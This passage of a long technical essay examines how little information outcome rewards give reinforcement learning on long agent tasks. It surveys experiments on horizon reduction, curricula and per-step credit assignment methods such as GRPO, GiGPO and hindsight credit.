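One of Ord's checks is doubtful. He assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, each storing about 30 bits, and that it trained on 10 trillion tokens. That gives it room to store 3 bits per token, which matches his estimate. But Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store about 0.2 bits per token, and the ratio for agents would fall from 3 million to 200,000, which is still very large.

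Ord cautions that the ratio compares upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the limit allows. He adds that developers can give partial credit, and that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also notes that bits differ in value, since it nearly always helps to know whether a program works, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little.

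Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits the breadth of what an agent learns. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman skill at single games, but DeepMind's Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose deliberately. If Ord is right, a developer could train an agent to do one kind of long task very well, but would need more episodes for each additional kind. He presents this as a hypothesis and has not measured it.

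### The information in a pass or fail

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, added a second factor. The information gained per unit of computation is the number of episodes per unit of computation multiplied by the information in each episode. Long episodes reduce the first number. The second depends on the pass rate p, and its maximum is the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

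An unlikely result carries more information than a likely one, and the formula averages over the two results. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, every episode carries 1 bit. At 1 per cent, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens once in 100 attempts, and each fail carries only 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits per episode. At 0.1 per cent, the average is about 0.011 bits.

In a guessing game, someone picks a number from 1 to 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to specify. A player who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average, because the answer is nearly always "wrong", as the player expected. A player who hears "higher" or "lower" needs about ten, since each answer rules out half of the remaining numbers. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports that 60 small training runs on a memorising task of this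 kind confirmed the theory, which predicts that learning from right-or-wrong rewards takes a number of episodes proportional to the range.

Longer tasks can therefore provide less information per step, both because episodes are longer and because pass rates are lower. The table shows this for a hypothetical agent that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right and fails the task after any mistake.

| Steps in the task | Pass rate | Bits per episode | Bits per million steps |
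|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.45 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.95 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0007 | 0.07 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps reduces the information per step by a factor of about 13,000. Longer episodes account for a factor of 10 and the lower pass rate for a factor of 1,300. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps also lowers the pass rate, but this makes each result more informative, because the 100-step task is so easy that its result is more predictable. A falling pass rate adds to the loss from longer episodes only once the model fails most of the time.

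The formula is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 99 per cent also gives only 0.08 bits. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who train on short tasks that the model already does well. In this example, a developer who could score each of the 1,000 steps separately would still get more information, about 11 bits in total, compared with 0.95 bits from a single result at the end. But those scores would not show whether the steps fit together.

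Patel also compared learning whether an answer passed or failed with being told the right answer, as in pre-training. His graph suggested that a pass or fail is more informative when the pass rate is above half, but readers pointed out that this is impossible. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to three possible answers, learning the right one provides 1.49 bits of information on average, compared with 0.91 bits for learning only whether its own guess was right.

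### Episodes that grow during training

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. He estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more pre-training takes a million times more reinforcement learning, which makes progress three times slower than with pre-training on a logarithmic scale. He suggested that the shortage of information was part of the reason.

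A commenter whom Ord addressed as Jacob raised an objection in the discussion under *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of the essay. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation for every bit, it starts far behind, but each further tenfold increase in computation should still help as much as it does in pre-training. For progress to be slower, the disadvantage would have to grow during training.

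Ord agreed, and longer episodes are a plausible candidate. Answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a companion model to DeepSeek-R1, grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number of steps taken, the total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times the steps. This would make progress about twice as slow on a logarithmic scale, rather than three times as slow. Jacob guessed 1.5 to 2 times, and he suggested controlling the length of episodes. The exact multipliers are uncertain, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin. But a developer who gives a model longer tasks as it improves will need more and more computation for each bit of information.

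### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replied to these arguments in July 2026 that reinforcement learning should be very slow if it gets so little information, yet it often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. He writes that ten steps can be enough for a clear improvement. But each step covers many episodes. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so ten steps of that size provide up to 5,120 bits.

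Millidge accepts the count but thinks a few thousand bits can be enough, because they concern exactly the result the developer wants. Most of the information in ordinary text has little to do with any particular task, and the relevant part can be lost among the rest. He calls this explanation speculative.

The hypothesis also requires the base model to be only a few bits away from a model that can do the task. For a single task that the base model passes with probability p, the distance to a model that produces only the base model's successful attempts is log₂(1/p) bits. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, that is 6.6 bits. An untrained model that picks each token at random is about 17,000 bits away from any particular program of 1,000 tokens. Many different programs would work, but nowhere near enough to reduce the distance to a few bits.

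Even a short distance can take many episodes to cover. At 0.08 bits per episode, collecting 6.6 bits takes about 80 episodes. At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, the distance is only 10 bits, but collecting them takes nearly 900 episodes. The number of episodes grows roughly in inverse proportion to the pass rate, which agrees with the earlier results on coverage.

This is why Millidge gives so much weight to mid-training, which is further next-token training on data that resembles the behaviour the developer wants. Ordinary web text has few examples of an agent working through a task. Mid-training can supply these examples and give the model feedback on every token, so that it completes tasks often enough for reinforcement learning to start and has less to learn from rewards. On this view, reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and older systems needed vast amounts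 of play to learn Atari games because they had to learn everything from rewards.

Programs like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from random parameters, aren't counterexamples because they learn from more than the final result. They search ahead at each move and train the network to predict which moves the search rated highest. One of Patel's readers estimated that this gives them hundreds of bits per game.

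Part of Millidge's evidence is weak. He writes that training a model on its own successful attempts, with feedback on every token, works less well than reinforcement learning, and infers that the number of bits can't be what matters. But if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the basic policy gradient also trains the model only on its successful attempts. The model generated the tokens itself, so with either method the only new information is that the attempt passed.

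A better test is to measure how much a model has to change. If the hypothesis is right, a very small change to a capable model's parameters should be enough, and the change needed should stay small on longer tasks as long as the pass rate is reasonable. If it grew quickly with task length, that would count against the hypothesis.

### How small a change is enough

Researchers can limit how much training changes a model by using an adapter, a small set of added parameters that they train while keeping the original model fixed. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. An adapter of the smallest standard size, with about 3 million parameters, did as well as training the whole model. There was reason to expect this, because the rewards from about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, carried at most 320,000 bits, well within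 the adapter's capacity. In supervised learning on large datasets, small adapters did worse than full training once they ran out of capacity.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent, while much larger updates reached about 95 per cent. Supervised training of 13 parameters reached only 83 per cent. On six harder tests, reinforcement learning with 196 parameters achieved 87 per cent of the average improvement from training the whole model.

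Since 26 bytes is 208 bits, the final model can hold at most 208 bits from its training, apart from a few choices such as the learning rate. This is good evidence that the base model was already close to solving these problems. The training run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for a total of 90,000 episodes. Their rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the update could store. So the limit of one bit per episode probably wasn't the reason the run used so many episodes. Fewer might have been enough, but Morris and colleagues' result doesn't show that training can work with only as many episodes as the update has bits.

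The improvement may also have been easy to achieve. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. In a second comparison, the untrained model scored 88 per cent on GSM8K, so part of the 15-point gain may come from how the test was run. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. Larger models needed smaller updates, which fits Millidge's hypothesis, but all the tests were in mathematics. A programming agent learning to plan a day's work may need a much larger change.

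The size of an adapter may not be a good measure of information. Gernitis tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford course report. In one condition the model got an outcome reward, and in another a larger model scored every token. If the number of bits determined the adapter size needed, token-by-token scoring should have needed a larger adapter. The smallest adapter matched full training in both conditions, but each run had only 1,600 episodes, which may have been too few to use up even that adapter's capacity.

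Gernitis also found that the outcome reward worked better. It raised the share of problems solved from about 38 per cent to 52 per cent on average, while token-by-token scoring raised it to 43 per cent. This supports the idea that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number. The larger model's tendency to write long answers may have lowered the token-by-token result, because the experiment cut answers off at 1,536 tokens.

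Feedback on every token can still make training much shorter. *SRPO* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns token by token from its own reflections. It states that methods of this type reach the same performance as reinforcement learning with a reward at the end in 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. For answers thousands of tokens long, a simple count of bits would predict thousands of times fewer steps, so most of the extra bits seem to be redundant or irrelevant to the task.

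### Learning from scratch and refining a capable model

The limit of one bit per episode is a serious obstacle to learning everything from outcome rewards. A model with 100 billion parameters can store about 200 billion bits, at 2 bits per parameter. Filling that capacity at one bit per episode would take 200 billion episodes, which is twice Barak's estimate and just as impractical for day-long tasks. A policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed this limit, but a different algorithm might, by learning from what the agent observes.

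The limit matters much less for a model that can already do most of the task. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. If each of those episodes ran to a million tokens, the model would write 5.3 trillion tokens. Developers already pre-train models on tens of trillions, although writing a token costs more than reading one. Direct training on that scale would be very expensive, but within what large developers already spend on computation. This calculation is not evidence that a capable model needs that many long episodes, or that a few thousand would be enough.

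## Experiments that change only the length of the task

Theory gives little idea of how many long episodes a capable model needs, so researchers have tried to measure how training changes as tasks get longer. Comparing ordinary short and long tasks doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones are usually harder in other ways. A week-long software project, for example, involves bigger design decisions and vaguer instructions than an hour-long one.

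*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can also lengthen a task, turning 20 operations into 80, so a long record of actions is often a sign of mistakes. In one of its examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers need tasks that follow the same rules and require the same knowledge but take different numbers of steps. Most such tasks are puzzles, chains of sums or simulated games, which are far simpler than a day of programming. They are useful for testing whether length causes problems in training, but they are a poor guide to the length at which a large developer could no longer afford the training.

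### A fixed cost and a cost that grows with the horizon

Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman ran an early experiment of this kind in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). At each step, the agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward for naming it correctly. Its answer has no effect on which digits come later. They varied the horizon by changing how many later rewards the training method credited to each answer, so a longer horizon added noise and nothing else. The number of samples needed was roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon:

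samples needed = a + b × horizon

The constant a is the amount of training the agent needs to learn to recognise digits. It would need this much even if each answer were credited only with its own reward. The other term is the amount of training needed to average out the noise.

The size of the constant a strongly affects how the total grows with the horizon. Suppose a is 1 million samples and b is 1,000 samples per step. Increasing the horizon from 1 step to 100 then raises the total by 10 per cent, from about 1 million samples to 1.1 million. Increasing it from 1,000 steps to 100,000, also a hundredfold increase, raises the total from 2 million to 101 million. Someone who measured the total at a horizon of 1 and assumed it grew in proportion to the horizon would predict 100 million samples at a horizon of 100, about 90 times the actual number.

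The "horizon length" view raised in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay makes a similar assumption. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds the experimental evidence for this view inconclusive and the theoretical evidence weakly positive. It adds that a simple application of the hypothesis will give poor estimates for long tasks, because developers can greatly reduce the training needed by reusing what a model learned elsewhere or by starting with easier tasks. For a language model, pre-training has already done much of the training that doesn't depend on the horizon. The compute still needed is therefore much smaller in total, but it may depend more heavily on the horizon.

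The digit task leaves out most of what makes long tasks difficult. An agent that guesses at random still gets a tenth of the digits right, so it always has successes to learn from, and a wrong answer doesn't affect later ones. Each step also has its own reward. In the earlier estimate, where training computation grew with the square of the horizon, a longer episode took more computation but still gave only one reward.

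### The same puzzle with more moves

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of task length on tasks where wrong moves do matter. They built versions of each task that had the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning but needed different numbers of actions. One task was Sudoku, in which the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains the digits 1 to 9. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an unofficial index entry on the study, the number of empty cells set the horizon. The entry lists the main model as Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and mentions further checks on a model with 4 billion.

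Lengthening the puzzles was enough to make training severely unstable, and the model's success rate could collapse instead of rising. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study, reports that this happened at difficulty levels with about 20 to 30 empty cells, while training on the two shorter levels went much better.

Kim and colleagues blame difficulties with both exploration and credit assignment. If one error spoils a puzzle, an agent that fills each cell correctly 90 per cent of the time completes only 4 per cent of puzzles with 30 empty cells. When one entry is wrong, a method such as GRPO also penalises the 29 correct ones, and a batch may contain too few attempts for these penalties to cancel out.

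They then tried two kinds of horizon reduction, which means any change that puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward:

- **Larger actions.** The agent could fill several cells in one turn. At three cells per turn, a puzzle with 45 empty cells takes 15 actions.
- **Rewarded subgoals.** The agent got a reward for completing part of the puzzle, such as one three-by-three block. A puzzle with 45 empty cells has five in an average block, so the reward comes after about five entries instead of 45.

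Both made training more stable and improved the results. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports the same benefits on web navigation and on Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player moves vehicles aside so that one car can leave the board. WisPaper adds that larger actions worked better when the model chose how many steps to combine than when the number was fixed.

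The reason larger actions help is less obvious. The agent still has to get all 45 cells right, so its chance of success would not change if it made errors at the same rate per cell. Perhaps many errors depend on the number of turns instead, for example because the model can misread the updated grid each turn. Fewer turns would then mean fewer errors, as well as less text for each reward to cover.

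According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again. This is good evidence that length causes the instability, since the puzzle itself was no harder.

But length may also cause instability for reasons other than credit assignment. Developers usually generate episodes with one program and calculate the updates with another, and the two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that these differences build up over long responses until training collapses. If one program's probability for every token were 0.1 per cent higher than the other's, its probability for a 10,000-token episode would be about 22,000 times higher. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel out. The paper proposes leaving an entire episode out of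 the update if the two programs' probabilities differ too much, which requires no change to the task.

Longer puzzles usually produce more tokens, so changing the length also changes this mismatch. Larger actions reduce the number of turns, and probably the number of tokens, so either explanation could account for their success. The success of rewarding subgoals is better evidence that credit assignment or exploration was the problem, as long as only the rewards changed and not the length of the episodes.

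Sudoku is also unusually well suited to subgoals. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so a program can check each block against it. A developer would need to know which half-finished designs will work to reward a programming agent partway through a task.

### Chains of school mathematics problems

*h1* tests the effect of task length without rewarding intermediate steps. It links problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and even with her savings and money from her family, she is $5 short. James then writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The model gets a reward only if it gives the correct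 final answer, 1,040.

*h1* trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, in five stages. The first used single problems, the second used chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 training steps and 200 sample problems. For comparison, other copies of the model received the same total computation but trained only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on an even mix of all five lengths. The table gives the percentage of test chains that each model solved.

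| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Even mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

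The curriculum nearly tripled the score on chains of five problems, while training on those chains alone lowered it. Training on single problems hardly helped with any of the chains. This is evidence against the simplest version of the modular argument, in which a developer teaches each short skill well and the model combines the skills without further training.

The starting model solved 83 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35 per cent. *h1* concludes that chains require skills of their own, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The format may also explain part of the gap by making the problems themselves harder, since a chain replaces ordinary numbers with references to earlier answers and can produce awkward quantities, such as a fraction of a page.

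The comparison with direct training also has weaknesses. A pass rate of 3.6 per cent is low, but it still gives the model some successes to learn from. If all chains were equally difficult, about 44 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would include a success, so a larger batch or a longer run might have worked. The result for the even mix is also suspicious. Two-fifths of its training chains had only one or two problems, yet it finished far below the starting model on chains of two. That looks more like an unstable training run than a fair measure of mixed-length training.

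The benefits extended to tasks unlike the training chains. Training on chains raised the score on propositional logic puzzles from 23 to 47 per cent, while ordinary training on single problems lowered it to 12 per cent. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students, the score rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent. *h1* describes this as a 2.06-fold gain, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the increase is fewer than two more correct answers. Performance on geometry fell slightly.

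*h1* gave each model up to 128 attempts at chains of six to eight problems, longer than any it had trained on, and the curriculum model still solved more of them than the starting model. This suggests that the curriculum did more than make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *R-Horizon* (2025) similarly joins existing problems, and reports that training on the joined problems also helped models use their reasoning tokens more efficiently.

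The experiment is consistent with the exponential saving that *h1* derives, but five lengths are too few to confirm it. The proof also assumes that each depth has separate parameters and that the model masters one depth before moving to the next. In the experiment, the model moved on after 200 training steps per stage, while it was still failing most chains of three. To succeed half the time on a 1,000-step task, a model would have to get each step right about 99.93 per cent of the time.

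### Robot tasks with a billion recorded steps

A lack of data might explain why direct training fails on long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with simulated robots. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour rather than by trying actions itself. Their collections ranged from 1 million recorded steps, the usual size, to 1 billion.

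In the four tasks, a robot arm had to move eight cubes into position or solve one of two button puzzles, and a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze. Park and colleagues removed other difficulties where they could, by giving the system exact positions instead of camera images and using recordings that covered the kinds of movement each task needed. They trained networks with 17 million parameters for 5 million steps.

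None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with 1 billion recorded steps, and all failed completely with eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving far below 100 per cent. A network with 591 million parameters did somewhat better on some tasks, but it took eight days to train and still did not master them. The standard methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so the recordings were probably adequate. But a task with fewer cubes is simpler as well as shorter, so this comparison does not isolate length.

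For a cleaner test, Park and colleagues used an artificial combination lock with up to 512 positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared two versions of a method that learns a value function, and the correct values are the same for both. The standard version calculates the value of each position from its estimate for the next one, so any error in that estimate carries over. With 512 positions, an error can pass through 512 estimates. The other version uses its estimate for a position several steps ahead, so errors carry over fewer times. With 64 steps, for example, an error would pass through eight estimates instead of 512.

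They found that accumulated error was strongly associated with poor performance, and that larger networks did not solve the problem. Looking several steps ahead also improved results on the robot tasks. Their own method, SHARSA, chooses intermediate goals as well, and it generally gave the best results. With horizon reduction, the original small networks did much better than the standard methods, and their results kept improving as the data grew.

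This problem differs from the one in the argument about language models, because the errors come from a value function that learns from its own estimates, and GRPO with an outcome reward has no value function. One standard method that does not learn values this way did much better than the others in the maze. Park and colleagues' results therefore give reason for caution about some ways of reducing noise over long horizons, but they are not evidence that training from a final reward can't work. They also show that more data and larger networks are not always enough to overcome a long horizon.

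### Lengthening episodes during training

Researchers have also tried curricula on multi-turn agents. *AgentGym-RL* trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions by searching, and varied the maximum number of turns. With a limit of five, training was stable but performance levelled off. With a limit of ten, the agent explored more but often fell into repetitive searching, and training collapsed. A schedule that gradually raised the limit did better than either fixed limit over about 300 training steps.

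The model's accuracy on a set of search questions rose from 19 per cent before training to 38 per cent after the full procedure, compared with 50 per cent for OpenAI's o3. The whole procedure produced this gain, so only the comparison of turn limits is evidence about the schedule.

The collapse at ten turns is surprising if credit assignment is the main cause. Under the quadratic estimate, doubling the length should roughly quadruple the computation needed, which isn't enough to explain a complete failure. The higher limit also gave the agent more time to answer the same questions, including more time to repeat itself, so the experiment is less informative about tasks that require more steps.

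*KLong* (2026) applies the same idea to much longer tasks, including some that don't fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. It first trains a model to imitate recorded attempts that have been cut into pieces, then uses reinforcement learning with time limits that increase in stages. It reports large improvements over strong comparison systems, but the training differs in so many other ways that the results do not isolate the effect of the time limits.

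Training can also start near the end of the task. The agent in the earlier example, which gets 99 per cent of steps right, almost never completes a 1,000-step task from the beginning. If it starts 100 steps from the end, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, which is often enough to learn from. Once it succeeds reliably from there, the starting point can move a little earlier in the task, and the agent soon reaches a situation it already knows how to handle.

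Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, did this with ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They started training near the end of a successful recorded attempt and moved the starting point backwards until the model could complete most training tasks from the real beginning. A further stage let it explore its own routes from there. The table compares their success rates with those of GRPO.

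| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Du and colleagues | 96.1% | 82.6% |

Besides using a curriculum, Du and colleagues changed how training assigns credit to the first and second parts of an attempt. CRPS, an earlier method that starts attempts from points along a recorded successful one, scored 83 per cent on ALFWorld and 61 per cent on WebShop with the smaller model. These scores suggest that the choice of starting point accounts for only part of the gains, although the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers and the training conditions may differ.

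Starting near the end also requires a recording of a successful attempt at each training task and a way to restore its intermediate states. No such recording exists for a task that no person or system has yet completed.

Longer training examples can also teach bad habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use a computer's command line from recordings of different lengths, up to about 16,000 tokens. Agents trained on the longest recordings were more persistent, which helped on tasks that required recovering from errors. But they sometimes broke a working script while trying to fix a minor formatting problem. On one simple text-editing task, the agent trained on 8,000-token recordings succeeded in five of eight attempts, compared with three of eight for the 16,000-token agent. With so few attempts,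 this difference could easily be due to chance, although the longer runs fit the same pattern.

### From short training tasks to longer ones

The case for learning from short tasks would be strongest if models could then do longer ones without further training. Kim and colleagues found some of this ability, which they call horizon generalisation. Models trained with reduced horizons did better on longer versions of the same task. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve puzzles with 45.

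The likely reason is that the model had become more accurate at each step. At 99 per cent accuracy per cell, it would complete 74 per cent of puzzles with 30 empty cells and 64 per cent with 45. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the same point about models that have already been trained. It finds that when models are given the knowledge and the plan for a task and only have to carry it out, larger ones keep going correctly for many more turns. But 45 cells is at most 2.25 times the number the model trained on, and generalising from a ten-minute task to a day-long one would require a far greater increase. WisPaper also notes that the Sudoku models did not transfer well to puzzles that required a new solving technique.

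*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links this ability, in agents that try to reach a given goal, to choosing the same action whether the agent is heading for a distant goal or for a point on the way there. Barak's self-driving car mostly does this, since the road out of New York is the same whether the destination is Ohio or Los Angeles. A programming agent often does not, since the quickest way to make one function pass its tests may not suit the rest of the program.

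*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that skills learned on short tasks carried over poorly to longer ones. After training on correct examples of four-step workflows, Qwen3-1.7B completed all workflows of that length, but only 25 per cent of those with eight steps and none with 16. Even when the researchers gave it a correct record of all earlier steps, it got only 69 per cent of the steps after the fourth right in eight-step workflows and 50 per cent in 16-step ones. At 69 per cent accuracy per step, it would complete four more steps about 22 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent observed.

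Training at the full length changed this result. The model was learning from correct examples rather than rewards, so credit assignment can't explain the failure. Longer workflows also accumulated more files and information, which the four-step examples had not prepared the model to handle.

In *h1*, most of the improvement on chains of five problems, the longest used in training, came from training on shorter chains. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 8.6 per cent of chains of five. Two more stages, including one on chains of five, raised this only to 9.8 per cent. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had 336 chains, which would make the difference four chains.

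Training at the full length of the test helped more when the chains were shorter. Training on chains of up to two gave 28.6 per cent on chains of three, and adding chains of three raised this to 37.8 per cent. The later stages also accounted for nearly all the improvement on the mathematics competition, where the score rose from 5.7 per cent after the third stage to 10 per cent after the fourth.

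These experiments support starting with short tasks and give developers good reasons to reduce the horizon wherever they can. They are much weaker support for Barak's forecast that nobody would train on the whole task, because the reverse curriculum, like *h1*, finishes with complete tasks and a reward for the final result. Horizon reduction also doesn't require a modular system. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same model chose the larger actions and carried them out.

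*h1* also tested whether a curriculum needs as many long examples as short ones. With somewhat fewer long chains and more short ones, the model did about as well as with equal numbers, but it had to process more tokens in training. A developer with few long tasks may therefore be able to compensate with more computation, at least when the long tasks are made from the same parts as the short ones.

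## Experiments that assign credit to single steps

A developer who can't shorten a task can still change how training divides credit among actions. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to give useful actions more credit and useless ones less. Most of these methods use no new outside information, and instead compare attempts with one another or have the model review its own actions.

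### How GRPO rewards a useless step

A typical task in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, is to heat an apple and put it on the counter. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this task and two succeed. GRPO turns the results into weights in three steps:

1. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.
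3. The weight of each attempt is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for a success and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for a failure.

Training applies this weight to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including its reasoning.

Suppose the agent opened an empty drawer during one of the successful attempts. Opening the drawer did nothing to heat the apple, but the command gets a weight of 1.73, the same as the command that put the apple in the microwave. If the agent also opened the drawer in one failed attempt, the two weights add up to 1.73 − 0.58, or about 1.15, so training still makes opening the drawer more likely.

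Picking up the apple is essential, but the agent might do it in both successes and four of the failures. The total is then 2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, which is also about 1.15, so training on these eight attempts reinforces the useless action as much as the essential one.

With more attempts, the credit for opening the drawer would average out to zero. But under the earlier noise estimate, long tasks take so much compute to train on because they need so many attempts. Methods that assign credit to single steps try to reach the same result with fewer attempts.

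*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out another fault in GRPO. It compares every action with the group's average, which estimates the chance of success at the start of the task. Once the agent is at the counter with a hot apple, its chance of success may already be 95 per cent, so its last action adds very little, but GRPO still gives that action full credit.

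### Learned value functions

A value function could correct both faults, because heating the apple would raise the estimated value and opening the drawer would not. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method still in wide use, trains a value function alongside the model.

The drawback of a value function for a language model is the extra memory and compute it needs, since it is usually another network of about the same size. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, note that training on human preferences with PPO can require up to four language models: the one being trained, a fixed reference copy, a reward model and the value function.

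Published comparisons of PPO and GRPO are mixed. Tan and colleagues reproduce earlier figures for Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld. With 1.5 billion parameters, PPO succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks and GRPO on 73 per cent. With 7 billion, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80 per cent against 78. Which method did better also depended on model size on WebShop, the simulated online shop. The differences between the methods on the larger models are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to think that value functions stop working as language models grow.

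### Attempts that reach the same situation

GiGPO, a method introduced in 2025, assigns credit to single steps without a value function by comparing attempts at the same task that reached an identical situation. For example, two agents might both be in the kitchen with the apple. If one goes to the microwave and succeeds while the other goes to the sink and fails, the difference in their results is fairly good evidence about that choice, because they started from the same point.

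GiGPO groups all the actions taken from the same situation, compares their results as GRPO compares whole attempts, and adds the result of this comparison to the ordinary GRPO weight. It needs no extra model or attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 91 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with GiGPO and 78 per cent with GRPO.

The method only helps if situations recur. The theorems showing that a longer horizon hardly increases the number of episodes needed for small problems depend on the same condition. Situations recur in ALFWorld because it has a limited number of places and objects and describes them in stock phrases. But two attempts at a programming task are unlikely to have identical files after 100 edits.

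GiGPO has done less well on search tasks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. With a 32-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 38 per cent and GRPO 33, but with an 8-billion-parameter model GiGPO scored slightly lower than GRPO. On GAIA, a set of research questions, GiGPO scored 13 per cent and GRPO 34.

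### Hindsight credit

Another approach, which dates from 2019, starts from the outcome. It asks how much likelier an action looks once the result is known. The answer is a ratio:

hindsight ratio = probability of the action, given that the attempt succeeded / probability of the action beforehand

Suppose an agent holding the apple goes to the microwave 20 per cent of the time. Once the agent holds the apple, 25 per cent of all attempts succeed, but 75 per cent of attempts that go to the microwave succeed. The share of successful attempts that went to the microwave is therefore 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 60 per cent. The hindsight ratio is 60/20, or 3. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1, so going to the microwave deserves extra credit. For all other actions together, the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5.

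The hard part is estimating the probability in hindsight. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, does this with the language model itself, by adding the successful final state to the model's input and calculating the probability it then assigns to each action. The model only has to process the existing attempt again, not generate new text, so this takes about 8 per cent of the training time. HCAPO then adds the result to the GRPO weight.

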